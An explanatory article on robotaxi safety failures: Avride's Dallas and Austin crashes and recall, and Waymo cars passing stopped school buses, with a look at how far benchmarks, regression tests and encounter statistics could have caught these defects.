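Avride runs robotaxis on Uber's platform in Dallas with a human operator in the driver's seat. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), videos show cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. Jones (2026) reports in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that one car hit the door of a parked truck, another hit a dumpster, and an operator is known to have tried to intervene in only one of the crashes.

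Existing benchmarks cover these failures best. Bench2Drive includes cut-ins and opening car doors, and NeuroNCAP places a stationary vehicle in the lane. It is unclear whether Avride ran tests like these, or whether its cars had detected what they hit. If a car detected the truck door but misjudged its position by half a metre, the detection would still count as correct at three of the four nuScenes distance thresholds, and possibly at all four.

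Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. It explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that the software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence", leaving the operator little time to react. The recall doesn't cover the failures to slow down or the stationary objects straight ahead.

Avride says that updates it finished installing by 27 April solved the problem. But it recognized the problem as a defect only in August, when it concluded that the earlier updates had fixed it. Fewer such crashes per mile after April would support that conclusion. The comparison has to account for mileage because a fleet that drives less will also crash less.

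### The school-bus fix

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly passed such buses, sometimes after slowing or stopping. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the defect to a bad interaction between two pieces of software. Its cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. In the first event that Waymo attributes to this defect, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted.

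The error was therefore in how the car interpreted an interaction, and better detection of the bus would not have prevented it. An ordinary regression test could have, if it had kept the new release behind a stopped school bus for long enough. Even log replay would be sufficient, because the bus doesn't move. But most closed-loop scenarios are too short. A NeuroNCAP test begins four seconds before a potential collision, while Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025) reports that one Austin bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute before a Waymo passed it. A car that passed a school bus illegally would also get a full NeuroNCAP score as long as it hit nobody, and no Waymo collision resulted from the defect.

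Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation" in a report that doesn't describe the tests. Austin's school district counted a 20th violation on 1 December, two weeks after the fix was complete, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

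An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the average human driver would be a poor standard here.

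Even a fully successful test of the November fix could have missed this failure. The fix stopped the car from putting a bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait, but here the car acted on false information from a person. To catch this, a test would have to include the remote worker, the video the worker sees and the time available to answer. None of the simulators or track trials described earlier does this.

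On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy works. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the fix. The fix therefore did not end the violations, but it may still have had an effect, because the period after it lasted almost a year and the period before it, counted from the first known event, lasted only eight weeks. Waymo's fleet was also driving more, and school districts were watching for violations.

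The number of stopped school buses the cars encountered is missing. With it, researchers could apply the 3/n rule to bus encounters as well as miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, Waymo would need 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation, all with the same relevant software and the same procedures for remote workers. A fleet of thousands might collect these within a school year, so this claim is much easier to check on the road than a claim about deaths.

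Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a violation can lead to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it.
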